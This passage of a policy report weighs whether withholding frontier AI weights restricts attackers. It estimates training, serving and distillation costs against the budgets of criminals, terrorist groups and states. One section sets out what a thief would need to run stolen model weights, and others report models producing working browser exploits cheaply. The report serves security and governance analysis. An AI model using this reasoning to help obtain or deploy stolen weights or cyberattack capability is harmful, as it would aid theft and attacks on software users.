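The gap was especially large in hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

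The evaluators also asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program on the victim's machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The assessment used only a few tests, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. In July 2026, K3 was almost as good as the best models at designing websites but much worse at breaking into browsers.

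### K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* is a different kind of case because its developer is a university in Abu Dhabi, not a Chinese company with millions of users. The largest model in the family activates 23.6 billion weights per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training. By the usual formula, this training took 2.4×10^24 operations, about a two-hundredth of the running example, and would cost $3.9 million at that example's prices.

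The university spent more than that on the project, because the calculation leaves out post-training, the experiments, the other five models, the generation of about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and training that the team threw away. Engineers rolled the largest model back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, usually after a spike in its error. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before an earlier one got it past the problem.

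In the university's own tests, the model ranked first or second among five recent open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks, although it was smaller than most of them. It also beat two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, on a bank customer-service test. Its main weakness was expert-level science. A well-funded university can therefore get close to good commercial models in practical skills, but this is weak evidence that it could match the strongest closed models in all areas.

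### What the followers spent

The lags also allow a direct check of the cost estimates, by comparing models that reached about the same level. The ECI scores and training compute figures below come from Epoch AI, and the costs assume 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, as in the running example.

| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5×10^26 | $800 million |
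| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6×10^25 | $106 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2×10^24 | $6.7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8×10^24 | $9.3 million |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months on about an 86th of the compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, it should have fallen by a factor of only 1.8 in that time, or 3.6 if it falls tenfold a year.

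Much of the discrepancy comes from Grok 4, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, and K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute less than six months later. The two annual rates would explain a factor of 1.7 or 3.0, which leaves a factor of roughly four to seven. Distillation could account for much of that. Training towards public tests may also have raised K2.5's score, and Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

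The model in the running example used as much compute as Grok 4. An experienced follower might match such a model's benchmark scores within a year, with a final training run costing tens of millions of dollars or less. The earlier estimate of a four-year wait for an actor with $10 million is therefore probably too long for a lab that already has everything except the compute for the final run.

Few organizations are in that position. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, and each had hundreds of staff. K3 probably required more. If Moonshot trained it on 400 tokens per active weight, as is typical of recent open-weight models, pre-training took 2.6×10^25 operations and would cost about $42 million. At the shares of spending that Denain and Wu found, the whole development programme would cost roughly $190 million to $430 million. Staying within a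 year of the frontier seems to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far less than the leaders spend but far more than most universities or criminal groups have.

### From a few followers to everyone

By the end of May 2026, at least eight developers had a model that scored as high as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. All eight are American or Chinese companies. The number of capable followers is growing, and CAISI noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. The critics of withholding are right that rivals can match a new model within months, if by rivals they mean companies like these. This does not show that a small company or a criminal group could do the same.

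But a group that can't train a model may not need to, because its training cost for that level falls to zero once any follower publishes its weights. The wait for such an actor is therefore

wait = the shortest, among followers that publish, of (time to catch up + delay before publishing)

This formula doesn't include the actor's own training budget. If a follower matches the running example after nine months and publishes the weights two weeks later, an actor with $10 million and one with $10,000 get them on the same day.

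Recent delays in publishing model weights have been short. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios.

The wait also depends on how many followers there are. If four developers catch up and each has an even chance of publishing, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%. This assumes that they decide independently, which may not be true. Most of the likely publishers are Chinese, so the Chinese government could delay or stop all of them by requiring a security review. Everyone else would then have to rely on developers in other countries or again pay the full cost of training.

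Published models can matter even when they trail the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, although Epoch measured it as six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

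## Working out what weights are worth without hardware and expertise

Publishing a model's weights spares others the cost of training it, but they still need chips to run it. Kimi K3 runs on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, whereas training the running example in 90 days takes 185,000 H100s. People who can't rent a server can pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

### How much memory a model needs

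A chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own fast memory, so the size of a model sets the minimum number of chips. There are eight bits in a byte, which gives

memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them with four bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a measured download size of 1,561 gigabytes. Every group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which adds about 88 gigabytes. Most of the remaining 73 gigabytes comes from the parts that Moonshot left uncompressed, such as the attention layers. The specification page *Kimi K3* lists these parts.

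That overhead determines which server can hold the model. Eight B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for 1.4 terabytes but 25 gigabytes too little for the real file. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 743 free, according to the cloud company Spheron. The gap is similar for K2.6, K3's smaller predecessor. It has about a trillion weights, so the formula gives 500 gigabytes at four bits, but vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* puts the requirement at about 640.

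The spare memory holds the model's records of active conversations. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), each K3 conversation takes about 430 megabytes across eight chips regardless of length, plus 27 kilobytes per token. A coding session of 150,000 tokens therefore needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

Older chips also work, but in larger numbers. Twenty H100s would have just enough memory for the file, but the software has to divide the model evenly between chips. Hyperstack says K3's dimensions allow 16 or 32 chips and nothing in between, so the practical minimum is 32 H100s. The deployment guide for the serving program SGLang, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists two servers of H200s or four servers of Huawei's Ascend chips as alternatives, so a Chinese company can run K3 without American hardware.

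In its launch post, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. This advice is for serving many customers cheaply. With more chips linked by fast connections, each chip holds fewer experts and can process more tokens at a time with each one.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model still needs all its memory

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. At two operations per active weight, each token takes about 2.1×10^11 operations, about a 27th of what it would need if the model used every weight.

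The server still has to keep every expert in memory, because the selection changes from token to token. In every layer, K3 picks 16 of 896 experts for one token and perhaps an entirely different 16 for the next. If the choices were random, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 84% of the experts in each layer (1 − (1 − 16/896)^100).

An owner without enough chips could keep most of the weights on a disk and load experts as needed. The weights active for one token take up at least 52 gigabytes. A disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds to load them, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take almost an hour and a half. Keeping in memory the parts that every token uses would shorten this, but the model would still be too slow for an agent that writes millions of tokens.

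### The price of three kinds of use

A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the hosting company Umans, puts the market price of a B300 at about 1.4 times that of a B200, or roughly $9.45 an hour. Eight B300s therefore cost about $76 an hour, or about $55,000 for a month of 730 hours.

The alternative is to buy tokens from a host. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens, and $0.30 per million input tokens that repeat text its servers have recently processed. Suppose somebody uses K3 heavily as a coding assistant. In a month it writes 5 million tokens and reads 220 million, of which 200 million are repeats. The bill comes to $75 for output, $60 for new input and $60 for repeated input.

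| Use | Chips | Renting the chips for a month | Buying tokens for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy user | 8 | $55,000 | $195 |
| 100 agents working nonstop | 24 | $166,000 | $116,000 |
| 10 million light users | 4,300 | $30 million | $54 million |

A single user who rents a server pays for chips that sit idle almost all the time. Renting them only for eight hours each working day would cut the bill from $55,000 to about $13,000. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the cost of training, but few individuals would pay it unless they had a strong reason to keep a host from seeing their work.

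The row for agents relies on a test in which LMSYS replayed real coding sessions on eight GB300s, a close relative of the B300. The chips handled 48 sessions at once and produced 541 tokens a second, or about 11 per session. At that pace, each agent writes about 30 million tokens a month. A hundred agents would need three such groups of chips, and the row assumes that a GB300 rents for the same price as a B300. The two prices are close because the chips are now busy, and an operator with steady work for them could reasonably choose either.

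The last row assumes each user reads and writes a million tokens a month in total, a fifth of them output. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip in its most efficient arrangement, counting both input and output. At that speed, 1,450 chips could process all the users' tokens, but people don't spread their requests evenly over the day, so the table assumes the chips are busy a third of the time. Agents would raise the cost sharply. If a million of the users worked like the heavy user in the first row, their tokens alone would cost $195 million a month.

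Each light user costs only about $3 a month in rent, so the barrier to a mass service is the total cost and the number of chips needed. Even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The largest services spend far more than the table shows. Anthropic spent over $3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, though that includes its research.

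Hosts don't appear to need a subsidy to charge these token prices. In a test with long, unrepeated inputs, Umans got 552 output tokens a second from one B300 server. At $76 an hour, the server's rent comes to $38 per million output tokens. At Moonshot's prices, a million output tokens and the accompanying input would sell for about $40. Ordinary coding traffic is probably more profitable, because much of its input is repeated and repeated input takes much less computing.

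These costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. If that continued, the heavy user's $195 would fall to between $20 and $39 within a year, although the work would by then run on a newer and smaller model. Supply is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

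### What free software supplies and what it leaves to the operator

Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, could run K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights. They load the model, split it across chips, queue requests and return answers in the format most AI applications expect. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command that starts the model on eight B300s.

Most of the hard engineering is inside these programs. K3's fixed-size memory changes with every token, so its developers had to rebuild functions designed for old records that never change. LMSYS raised the speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens a second with 15 optimizations. A change to how the chips share conversation records increased the capacity of eight GB300s from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens, or from 10 long coding sessions to 81. Anyone who downloads the software gets these improvements without needing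 to understand them.

Hyperstack's test shows how little preparation a basic installation takes. The test used 32 H100s at $2 each per hour, a low price because Hyperstack can take them back at short notice. K3 was answering questions after 52 minutes and about $55, most of it spent downloading the file. But it was very slow, at 5.8 tokens a second. At that speed, someone running one request at a time would pay about $3,100 per million output tokens, some 200 times Moonshot's price. Hyperstack sells this hardware and benefits from making the process look easy, but it published its logs and its slow speeds.

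Running the model well takes more skill. Umans had K3 online within a day of its release, without advance access or help from Moonshot. But its first setup, with 16 B200s, could safely run only two agents at once. With four or eight agents, it filled its memory and stalled. The company spent most of a week comparing setups and writing small software fixes before it opened the service to all customers.

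Speculative decoding can speed up a model for one operator and slow it down for another. It uses a small helper model to guess several tokens ahead, so that the large model can check them all in one step. In vLLM's test, it raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Umans found that it cut total output by 27% with eight sessions at once on SGLang, because the large model rejected most of the guesses. An operator needs enough expertise to measure whether it helps in their own setup.

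Some mistakes are hard to notice. An early version of one SGLang component used a slightly wrong formula, and the answers looked correct while the model's internal memory gradually drifted. Moonshot warns that K3's quality may become "highly unstable" if an application fails to return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn, and Hyperstack says most standard client software drops that reasoning automatically.

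Solving these problems takes a few capable server engineers, not the hundreds of staff behind a frontier training programme. Changing the model's behavior takes somewhat more resources. LMSYS trained a small set of additional weights on top of K3 for 12 hours with 64 GB300s, which would cost about $7,300 at the B300's price. The model then solved 23 problems on a 30-question mathematics contest, up from 13. Part of the gain may come from learning to give shorter answers, since any answer longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong.

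### What compression costs in quality

Storing weights with fewer bits is the easiest way to run a model on less hardware. For a model of K3's size, the formula gives these figures before overhead:

| Bits per weight | Size | Eight-chip B300 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 3 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | 1, with room for a second copy |

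Compression rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Four bits allow 16 values and two bits only four, so rounding errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. Moonshot reduced the effect of these errors by training K3 with four-bit rounding from the supervised stage of post-training onward, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Training could then adjust the other weights to compensate.

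As a partial check, LMSYS compared the probabilities that a four-bit copy of K3 gave to the tokens it wrote with those from a copy that calculates with 16-bit numbers. The KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was about 0.002. That corresponds to a typical difference of around 6% in a token's probability, for example 47% instead of 50%. But the 16-bit copy probably came from the same published file, which Moonshot had already compressed. If so, the test shows only that four-bit serving adds small errors, and doesn't measure what Moonshot lost by compressing the model.

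At two bits, K3 would fit on one B200 server with plenty of room. But it wasn't trained to run at such low precision, so an owner would have to test whether it could still do the work, especially on long tasks, where small errors accumulate. A smaller model at four bits might well be better.

### Published weights and stolen ones

When a developer publishes weights, commercial hosts compete to run them. LMSYS thanks seven companies for serving K3 with SGLang, including Google Cloud, DigitalOcean and Nebius. CoreWeave rents out private copies, each on at least eight GB300s. A host's customer needs no chips and almost no technical skill, and pays only for the tokens it uses. The host can see the customer's requests and close the account, as a developer that keeps its weights private can, but the customer can then go to another host or rent chips.

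A thief can't rely on this hosting market to run stolen weights, because a reputable host that offered them openly would risk lawsuits and prosecution. The thief has to rent or own the chips, which raises the monthly cost for a single user of a K3-sized model from $195 to as much as $55,000.

The thief may also lack the code and technical details needed to run the weights. The developers of vLLM and SGLang worked with Moonshot before K3's release and still had to write new code for its attention layers, mixture-of-experts layers and image processing. A thief with only the weights would have to work out how the layers fit together, how the model divides text into tokens and which markers separate a question from an answer. A mistake in any of these could make the model produce nonsense or slightly worse answers. An insider could steal the serving code too, which would remove much of this difficulty.

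That code may not run on chips the thief can rent. Google, for example, designs its own TPUs for its models, and software written for TPUs doesn't work on Nvidia's chips. The weights can be converted, but engineers would have to rewrite the routines optimized for speed and check that the converted model gives the same answers.

These obstacles would delay a well-equipped thief by weeks or months, and the savings are enormous. The hypothetical model in the running example would have about 456 billion active weights if its developer trained it on 400 tokens per active weight. If it were also as sparse as K3, it would have 12.3 trillion weights in total. At four bits per weight and with K3's overhead, the file would be 6.8 terabytes. Four B300 servers could run it for $221,000 a month, less than a three-thousandth of the $800 million cost of the final training run. A thief who had only a 16-bit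 version and couldn't compress it without ruining it would need eleven servers, at about $600,000 a month.

If a thief published the weights, volunteers could work together on the missing software, and hosts in countries that don't enforce the owner's rights might offer the model. Over time, the stolen weights would become nearly as usable as weights released by their owner.

### What reaches ordinary hardware

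Most people will never rent a B300 server, but small models can now do what only large ones could before. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 53 on an index of several tests in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, had scored 52. Stored at four bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 15 gigabytes, less than half of the RTX 5090's memory.

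Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was already three to seven months behind the best closed models. If Osman is right, consumer hardware will by then be about two years behind the frontier, at least twice as far as Epoch AI measured in 2025. This is one person's prediction, though he calls it conservative, but it suggests that the one-year lag may no longer hold for the most demanding work.

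In either case, the consumer gets a new, smaller model. K3 itself would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s and would run very slowly across that many linked gaming chips.

Dangerous AI capabilities can become affordable before they are available in models that run on a gaming chip. In October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to produce working Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each. That figure probably excludes the researchers' time, and an attacker would need some of their expertise. Still, almost any criminal group could afford that sum, and a few months earlier people expected such results only from restricted models.

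GLM-5.3 also needs only modest hardware. At four bits, its weights would take up about 370 gigabytes, which would fit on one server with eight H100s. Renting that server would cost about $16,000 a month at October's rate of $2.74 per chip-hour. K3 has nearly four times as many weights. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training, so anyone already running GLM-5.2 could switch to it without adding chips. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and Z.ai reports that Chinese security teams working with it found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

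## Comparing the costs with what different actors can spend

If replicating a model costs $800 million, OpenAI can afford it but a university can't. Whether withholding the weights restricts an actor therefore depends on its budget, and there is little evidence about the budgets of many of the actors people worry about. Cults and terrorist groups don't publish accounts, and a state's income is a poor guide because it far exceeds what the state would spend on one AI model.

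### RAND's five tiers of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources they can put into a single operation. RAND made the scale to help AI developers protect their weights, and the report describes the security that should stop attackers in each tier from stealing a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the tier definitions and applies them to the theft of research methods.

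| Tier | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, insiders |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
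| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An actor can often spend far more in total than its budget for one operation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 tier-4 operations a year, which would cost over $1 billion at $10 million each. The scale also jumps from $10 million to $1 billion, and many of the organizations that matter most for replication fall in between. Two of them are MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million a year on R&D compute, according to Denain and Wu's reading of the companies' listing documents.

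The tiers are more useful for judging who could use stolen weights. RAND names only two things a thief would still need: the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the compute to run the model. The hypothetical model in the running example would need four servers, which together cost about $221,000 a month. A tier-2 budget of $10,000 would pay for less than a day and a half, and a tier-3 budget of $1 million would pay for four and a half months.

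### What real organizations have had to spend

The richest non-state attackers have had more money than the tiers suggest. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). That wealth exceeded the cost of the running example's final run, but Aum might not have been able to spend it all, because it included businesses such as restaurants and a computer shop.

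Aum also shows why a group's capabilities shouldn't be judged by its wealth alone. It recruited scientists in Japan and Russia and made sarin, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, as saying that biological work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas suitably trained people can make chemical agents by following a recipe. Training an AI model is closer to following a recipe because much of the method is in published code, but a very large run still takes practice that few people have.

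Islamic State had an income closer to a government's. ICSR's *Caliphate in Decline* (2017) puts its revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The Combating Terrorism Center cites a US Treasury estimate of about $1 billion for 2015, which fits that decline. Most of the money came from taxes, oil and looting, which all depended on holding territory, and the group also had to use it to fight a war and run cities. An AI programme needs steady funding for years, but Islamic State lost more than half of its revenue in two.

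Public model programmes in middle-sized countries have been modest so far. The roughly 6 million chip-hours used for Switzerland's Apertus-70B would cost $12 million at $2 an hour, and pre-training South Korea's A.X K2 would cost about $2.6 million. Neither figure includes staff or experiments, and both governments could spend far more.

Large companies already spend billions of dollars on AI development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion in the first half of 2026. Leading states have comparable sums to spend on a single purpose. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. RAND also cites an estimate that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in such operations.

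North Korea has since acquired much more. In October 2026, hackers stole over $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) also attributes the theft to North Korea, based on how the funds moved. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017, with $7.4 billion of the total stolen in 2026.

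North Korea can't spend all of that. Part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers can freeze them, and TRM Labs reports that issuers and one network's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. They also lost money by converting stablecoins in a hurry. Chainalysis describes them swapping $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, a 12% loss in about 20 minutes. What remains after laundering also has to pay for weapons, which US agencies call a major use of such thefts. An AI budget of $2 billion is therefore a high estimate for a state like this, but no longer an implausible one.

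### What stops each actor first

The table below gives each type of actor an assumed budget, most of them based on the cases above, and names the resource it would fall furthest short of. It uses the running example and four prices from earlier sections:

- **Training from scratch:** $800 million for the final run and at least $3.5 billion for a follower's whole development programme.
- **Further training for one skill:** at least $11 million, made up of $9 million of computing and $2 million of practice tasks.
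- **Distilling one skill:** about $64,000 for a small open-weight model.
- **Running obtained weights:** $221,000 a month for a private copy.

| Actor | Assumed means | Training from scratch | Further training for one skill | Distilling one skill | Running obtained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | Money | Money | Money | Money |
| Criminal or terrorist group | $10 million | Money | Money | Data | Staff |
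| University | $12 million | Money | Money | Data | None |
| AI start-up | $200 million a year | Money | Data | Data | None |
| Large AI company | $5 billion a year | None | None | Data | None |
| Middle-sized state, free to buy chips | $2 billion | Staff | Staff | Staff | None |
| State under chip controls | $2 billion | Chips | Chips | Data | None |
| Leading state | Several billion a year | None | None | None | None |

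Data usually limits distillation because the model being trained needs a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model's developer can refuse the requests or close the account. A large AI company may instead have no stronger model to learn from.

The last column is for an actor that has to run the weights itself. If the developer has published them, the actor can pay a commercial host to run them instead, which even the individual can afford. At Kimi K3's prices, $10,000 covers more than four years of heavy use.

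Money also limits the middle-sized state, although the table lists only staff as a constraint. Its $2 billion covers the final training run but not a follower's $3.5 billion programme, most of which is spent finding out what works. Stolen research methods could close that gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories as well as on servers. The state would still need people who could apply them.

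### A terrorist group with $10 million

Ten million dollars is about half a percent of Islamic State's revenue in its best year, so a large terrorist group could plausibly raise that much. It would pay for one-eightieth of the running example's final run. At $2 per chip-hour, it would also cover the computing for DeepSeek-V3's final run, but there would be no reason to repeat that run because the model is free to download.

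If costs fall between threefold and tenfold a year, a group like this could afford the running example in 1.9 to 4.0 years, counting only the final run, or 2.5 to 5.3 years, counting a follower's experiments as well. These estimates are too low because they assume that the group already has a research team. Ten researchers at $1 million each would use up its whole budget in a year.

The group has no reason to wait that long if a follower publishes a model that does the same thing. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by perhaps six to ten months on a broad range of work. Once such a model is available, the group could rent a server for a K3-sized model for 15 years with $10 million. It would then have more than enough money, and would be limited by its skill in using the model and by whatever else its plans require.

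Distillation might let the group get one narrow skill sooner, since the computing and the answers to train on cost less than 1% of its budget. But the group would need a service that shows the skill and a member who can recognize wrong answers. If the group tried to steal a model instead, a developer whose security stops tier-3 attackers should be able to stop it.

Withholding weights therefore restricts the group, probably for months under current publishing habits. The restriction would last two to five years or more if every capable follower also kept its weights private.

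### A state with $2 billion and few chips

By contrast, a state with $2 billion and no chip industry of its own would struggle more to find a chip supplier than to pay for the chips. It could afford to rent them for the final run at either $2 or October's $2.74 an hour. The full programme, at $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion, exceeds its budget now but would come within it in six to thirteen months if costs fell threefold a year.

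Under the American rule of November 2026, however, a data center abroad needs a license to provide companies from an embargoed country with more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power. That amount would be enough for a 90-day training run after five years if better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, or after 2.4 years if they cut it to a tenth. Newer chips wouldn't shorten the wait, because the limit applies to total processing power, so the state could rent fewer of them.

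Buying chips illegally would help, but money would then be short. At $50,000 per H100, including the building, $2 billion would pay for 40,000 chips, and presumably fewer if they were smuggled. Even 40,000 chips would take 14 months to finish the final run, and no money would be left for experiments, electricity or staff.

Training a published model further is more realistic. With 758 chips, adding one skill would take about eight months at the low end of the cost range and 12 years at the high end. Running a finished model is easier still. This report's example needs 32 B300 chips, well below the limit, and renting them would barely affect the budget.

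Stealing a withheld model is therefore the cheapest way for this state to get one. A tier-4 operation costs up to $10 million, or half a percent of the budget, and even a tier-5 operation would use only half of it. According to RAND, the weights of one or perhaps two leading models had already leaked permanently by 2024. The Binance theft shows that North Korean hackers can get past a rich company's defenses, but not that they could copy a frontier model. The weights take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make theft easier to notice or prevent.

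The cost of training would delay this state by roughly two to five years, mainly because of the shortage of chips. It could get a comparable model sooner if the developer fails to protect the weights or if someone publishes an equally good one.

### Rich actors may be the most dangerous

Cost barriers stop the poorest actors first, and critics can fairly object that the richest could do the most damage. A leading state can train a model like the running example, steal one, or order a domestic company to build one. Withholding the weights only means that the state must use one of these methods instead of downloading the model.

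But publishing the weights wouldn't remove that danger, and it would give the same capability to thousands of others. A few states and companies are also easier to watch and negotiate with. Pilz and colleagues argue that if the most severe risks come from the most capable models, governments can address them by overseeing the largest developers, at least for a time. Most governments also have something to lose from retaliation, while a cult that expects the world to end, as Aum did, may not care about it.

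This answer is less convincing for a state like North Korea, which has stolen billions despite sanctions. If such a state is the main concern, a developer gains more from better security than from high training costs. Withholding the weights is still necessary, because security can't protect weights that anyone can download.

### Older models may be dangerous enough

A related objection is that an attacker doesn't need the newest model. The man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with models that were not the best of 2026, and by October an open-weight model could produce working Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each. Withholding the next model would not hinder attackers who can already do what they want with these.

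The cost barrier can still matter for capabilities that first appear in the next model. Harm also depends on defenses. A model that finds last year's software flaws is much less dangerous after people have fixed them, so a capability can become less dangerous as it spreads.

That doesn't happen in fields that strongly favor the attacker, where a delay helps only with other preparations, such as stockpiling medical supplies. Pilz and colleagues urge governments to act early on capabilities in these fields. Aum's failures suggest that a model alone may not be enough for a biological attack, but they would be less reassuring if a model could coach beginners through the practical work.

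### What a delay can buy

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations to give them time to find and repair flaws in their own software. Attackers couldn't buy access to the model or download it, so the defenders had a head start.

The length of the defenders' head start depends on what counts as catching up. In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards. The defenders had about four months before an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do some of the same work. scaling01 projects that they have perhaps nine to eleven months before an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's general capability.

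The value of those months depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, for example, they will have repaired 34% after four months and 69% after eleven. If they repair a fifth each month, they will reach 59% after four months. Giving more defenders access can therefore achieve nearly as much as a much longer delay, although each additional customer is another account that an attacker could take over.

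A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks took advantage of that delay. Finding many new flaws can even help attackers for a while if developers publish fixes faster than users install them. Speeding up updates may be the best use of the head start, because faster updates continue to help after it ends.

Pilz and colleagues point out that society's ability to limit harm depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the leading developer that discovers it to malicious or careless actors. They recommend that governments require large developers to test for such capabilities, and that governments arrange for developers to share the results. If a company withholds a model without telling anyone why, it wastes much of the time gained by the delay.

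Anthropic could also control access only to its own model. The UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar jump in hacking ability for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the head start depended partly on how carefully OpenAI chose and monitored its customers. No one has publicly measured how many attacks the restriction prevented. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, for a period of months, defenders could use such a model and most attackers could not.

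### Researchers and small firms pay too

Costs that prevent a terrorist group with $10 million from replicating a frontier model also exclude a university with $12 million. Universities and small firms far outnumber terrorist groups, and they lose something every time a developer keeps a model private, whereas keeping it private is beneficial only if somebody would have misused it.

Most firms lose less than researchers when a model's weights aren't published. They can buy a closed model's answers as easily as an open one's, though they have to send their data to the developer and accept its prices. Competition between models can greatly affect those prices, as when K3 came out 40% cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers without the weights can't examine the model's inner workings, rerun an old experiment on a model the developer has withdrawn, or retrain the model to test an idea. With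 published weights, such work can cost only a few thousand dollars, as LMSYS's additional training of K3 showed.

Supporters of withholding can reply that these users, too, face only a delay, because an open-weight model of similar ability usually follows within a year. A developer can also give trusted researchers special access, as Anthropic did for defenders. Both replies have some force, but special access favors well-known institutions and lets the developer decide who may study its product. The open models that shorten the delay also exist only because other companies don't withhold theirs.

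The losses to legitimate users are therefore easiest to justify when a model has a new and dangerous skill, defenders can use the extra months, and the developer sets a date to review the restriction. Withholding the weights of a model that adds little to what anyone can already download may still make commercial sense, but it does little for safety, and researchers lose just as much.
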